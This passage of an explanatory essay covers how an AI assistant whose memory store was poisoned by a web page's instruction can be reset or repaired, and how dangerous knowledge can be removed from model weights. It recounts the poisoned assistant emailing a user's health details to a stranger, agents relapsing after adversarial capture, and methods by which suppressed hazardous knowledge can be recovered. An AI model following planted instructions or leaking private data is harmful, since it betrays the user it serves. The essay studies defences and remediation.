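Replay works better than rollback when the date is uncertain. Yao and colleagues prove that replay from an earlier clean state gives the same result and only takes longer, so replaying from 1 April would use more computing time, while rolling back to 1 April would erase another month of Mara's memories. If investigators don't know which page was responsible, though, the replayed assistant will read it again.

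Sorting memories by source avoids the need for a date. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed format for agents' memory operations, records where each entry came from. In a test of seven recovery procedures, the researchers planted 30 harmful entries in a store and scored each procedure with

$$RC = \mathrm{HarmonicMean}(ER, UR) \times RR$$

where $ER$ measures how much of the harmful content is gone, $UR$ how much useful memory is left and $RR$ how well the store resists the harm coming back. Doing nothing scores zero because $ER$ is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because $UR$ is. A procedure with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 would score about 0.65. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source did best, at 0.64. Software that looks for suspicious wording scored 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements with nothing odd about their wording. The test favours a procedure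 that uses memorywire's own labels, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. Labels also fail if the source is trusted but wrong. Mara might have copied the instruction from the page into the chat herself, and the store would then credit it to her.

If much of the store is harmful, picking out bad entries may stop working. *MemAudit* (2026) tests a method that traces bad behaviour back to individual memories. On question answering, the method stopped the attack completely at every contamination level up to 20%, with all three language models. On a second set of tasks, it worked at 15% but failed at 24% and above, because harmful memories that supported one another no longer stood out from the rest. At that point, *MemAudit* suggests rolling back or cleaning the whole store. For an assistant like Mara's, the provider could start from an empty store and ask her to confirm a short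 list of facts, which would take her a few minutes.

### What the assistant has already done

None of the four remedies brings back the five emails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, which an operator can always roll back by truncating its context, from the state of the world, which an operator can only partly roll back. The first claim is too optimistic for an agent with a memory store, because truncating the context doesn't change the store, but the second holds for any agent.

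*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts an agent's outside actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and proposes that a company's rules explicitly authorise any non-compensable action before the agent takes it. In Mara's case, the provider can cancel an appointment. If she paid a deposit, she might get only some of it back. Nobody can make the stranger forget why she saw a doctor. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore does not treat a restored local file as proof that a disclosure has been undone.

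A reset can make the outside damage harder to deal with, because a rolled-back or replayed assistant has no memory of sending the emails. It can't warn Mara, and it may book appointments that already exist. The provider should keep a record of outside actions in a place the reset doesn't affect, and use it to tell Mara what happened and to stop the assistant from repeating those actions. *Can You Undo It?* mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects to prevent such repetition.

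The old state may also be less safe in July than it was in May. On 3 May the stranger knew nothing about Mara. He now knows her name, her clinics and the reasons for five visits, and could write a much more convincing message to the same trusting assistant.

### Independence or a match with the twin

Many operators would accept a complete wipe after an attack, even though it meets only the causal standard. The harm came from acting on the page's instruction, and an assistant with an empty store can't do that. Matching the twin that never saw the page may not even be desirable, because that twin would trust the page tomorrow. Operators would rather have an assistant that carries a warning about the page. The warning makes the assistant differ from its twin, and strictly it also breaks the causal standard, because the warning's content depends on the page's content. The sensible solution is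 to treat the warning as a new message from the operators and give it to both agents before comparing them.

The argument for the twin is that the remaining state can be independent of the page and still be bad. A wiped assistant doesn't know about Mara's allergy, and that could hurt her more than the emails did. It may also have lost a safeguard, such as the line "Ask Mara before sharing health details". Without that line, it would share them freely whatever the page had said, so it would still pass the causal standard. The twin would have kept the line. Matching the twin also lets operators reuse earlier evidence. If the assistant did well in safety tests in April, a twin that has since received only Mara's ordinary messages probably deserves similar trust, while a wiped assistant is a configuration nobody has tested.

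A safety reset seems to require at least independence and a list of memories that must survive. Chen, Xie and colleagues score repairs this way, without a twin. Writing the list is easy for an assistant that holds a few dozen facts. But nobody could list every useful memory of an agent that has run a company's purchasing for a year, so matching the twin is a better target for that agent, because it preserves those memories without a list. If the provider can't replay the history, it has to use a list and accept that some useful memories will be lost.

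Whichever test the provider uses, it should repeat the test over time. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studied groups of agents whose behaviour adversarial members had captured. After the researchers removed the source of the harm, the remaining honest agents returned to their earlier behaviour within 9 rounds in all four runs, but they relapsed in every run between rounds 48 and 56. Groups in which the researchers replaced or neutralised the source did not relapse, but the researchers watched them for only 55 and 60 rounds, compared with 90 for the others, so these runs can't be used to rank the remedies. A provider that checked Mara's assistant for a week and closed the case could miss a later relapse, particularly if her travel assistant shares the memory store and still follows the rule.

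### Dangerous knowledge in the weights

In training, a model may learn skills such as hacking, or facts that would help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer may want to remove them. Making the model independent of a particular record does little to help, because the same knowledge usually comes from many documents. A model trained without one of them would perfectly match a model that never saw it, but could still explain the dangerous procedure. Because a capable person might extract the knowledge, the accessibility standard applies, with a strong observer who may have the weights and be able to train the model further.

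Studies from 2025 found that many removal methods fail against that observer. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), ordinary safety training changes the weights only slightly and hides dangerous knowledge without removing it. Earlier research had shown that the knowledge can come back through unusual prompts or even by accident, and that specialised unlearning methods are also easy to reverse. One reason, according to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), is that a model can keep the knowledge but acquire neurons (small computing units inside it) that suppress it, and further training can undo the suppression. The paper tests whether the knowledge returns after users train the model on a small part of the removed material, and also after harmless training on unrelated data. The second case matters because customers routinely adapt models to their own work and could accidentally bring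 dangerous knowledge back.

Both papers propose methods meant to make erasure last longer, and the MUDMAN researchers report much better results than earlier methods on several models. This is still a modest claim because the earlier methods were easy to reverse, and an observer with more time or money than the testers may succeed where they failed.

Xu, Du and colleagues would count a removal as successful only if

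$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p$$

for every route $p$ by which the knowledge could come out, every kind of access or attack $a$ that the testers declared, and every time $h$ at which they look again. $V$ measures how much of the target's influence is left, and $\epsilon_p$ is a limit set in advance. The model must also keep its other abilities. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported, even if all the others went well.

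The observer also needs a baseline, because further training can teach dangerous knowledge to a model that never had it. A fair test would give her the cleaned model and a similar model trained without the subject, allow the same amount of further training for each, and compare how quickly they become useful to her. If the cleaned model becomes useful after 50 examples and the other needs 5,000, most of the knowledge was still in the weights. Training the second model is expensive, so a developer might have to compare a smaller pair and hope the result holds for the full-size models.

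Keeping evidence is riskier here than it was for the false instruction. Investigators can store the web page's text indefinitely with little danger, but an uncleaned copy of the weights still contains everything the developer removed. A thief who obtained that copy would not need to recover anything from the cleaned model.
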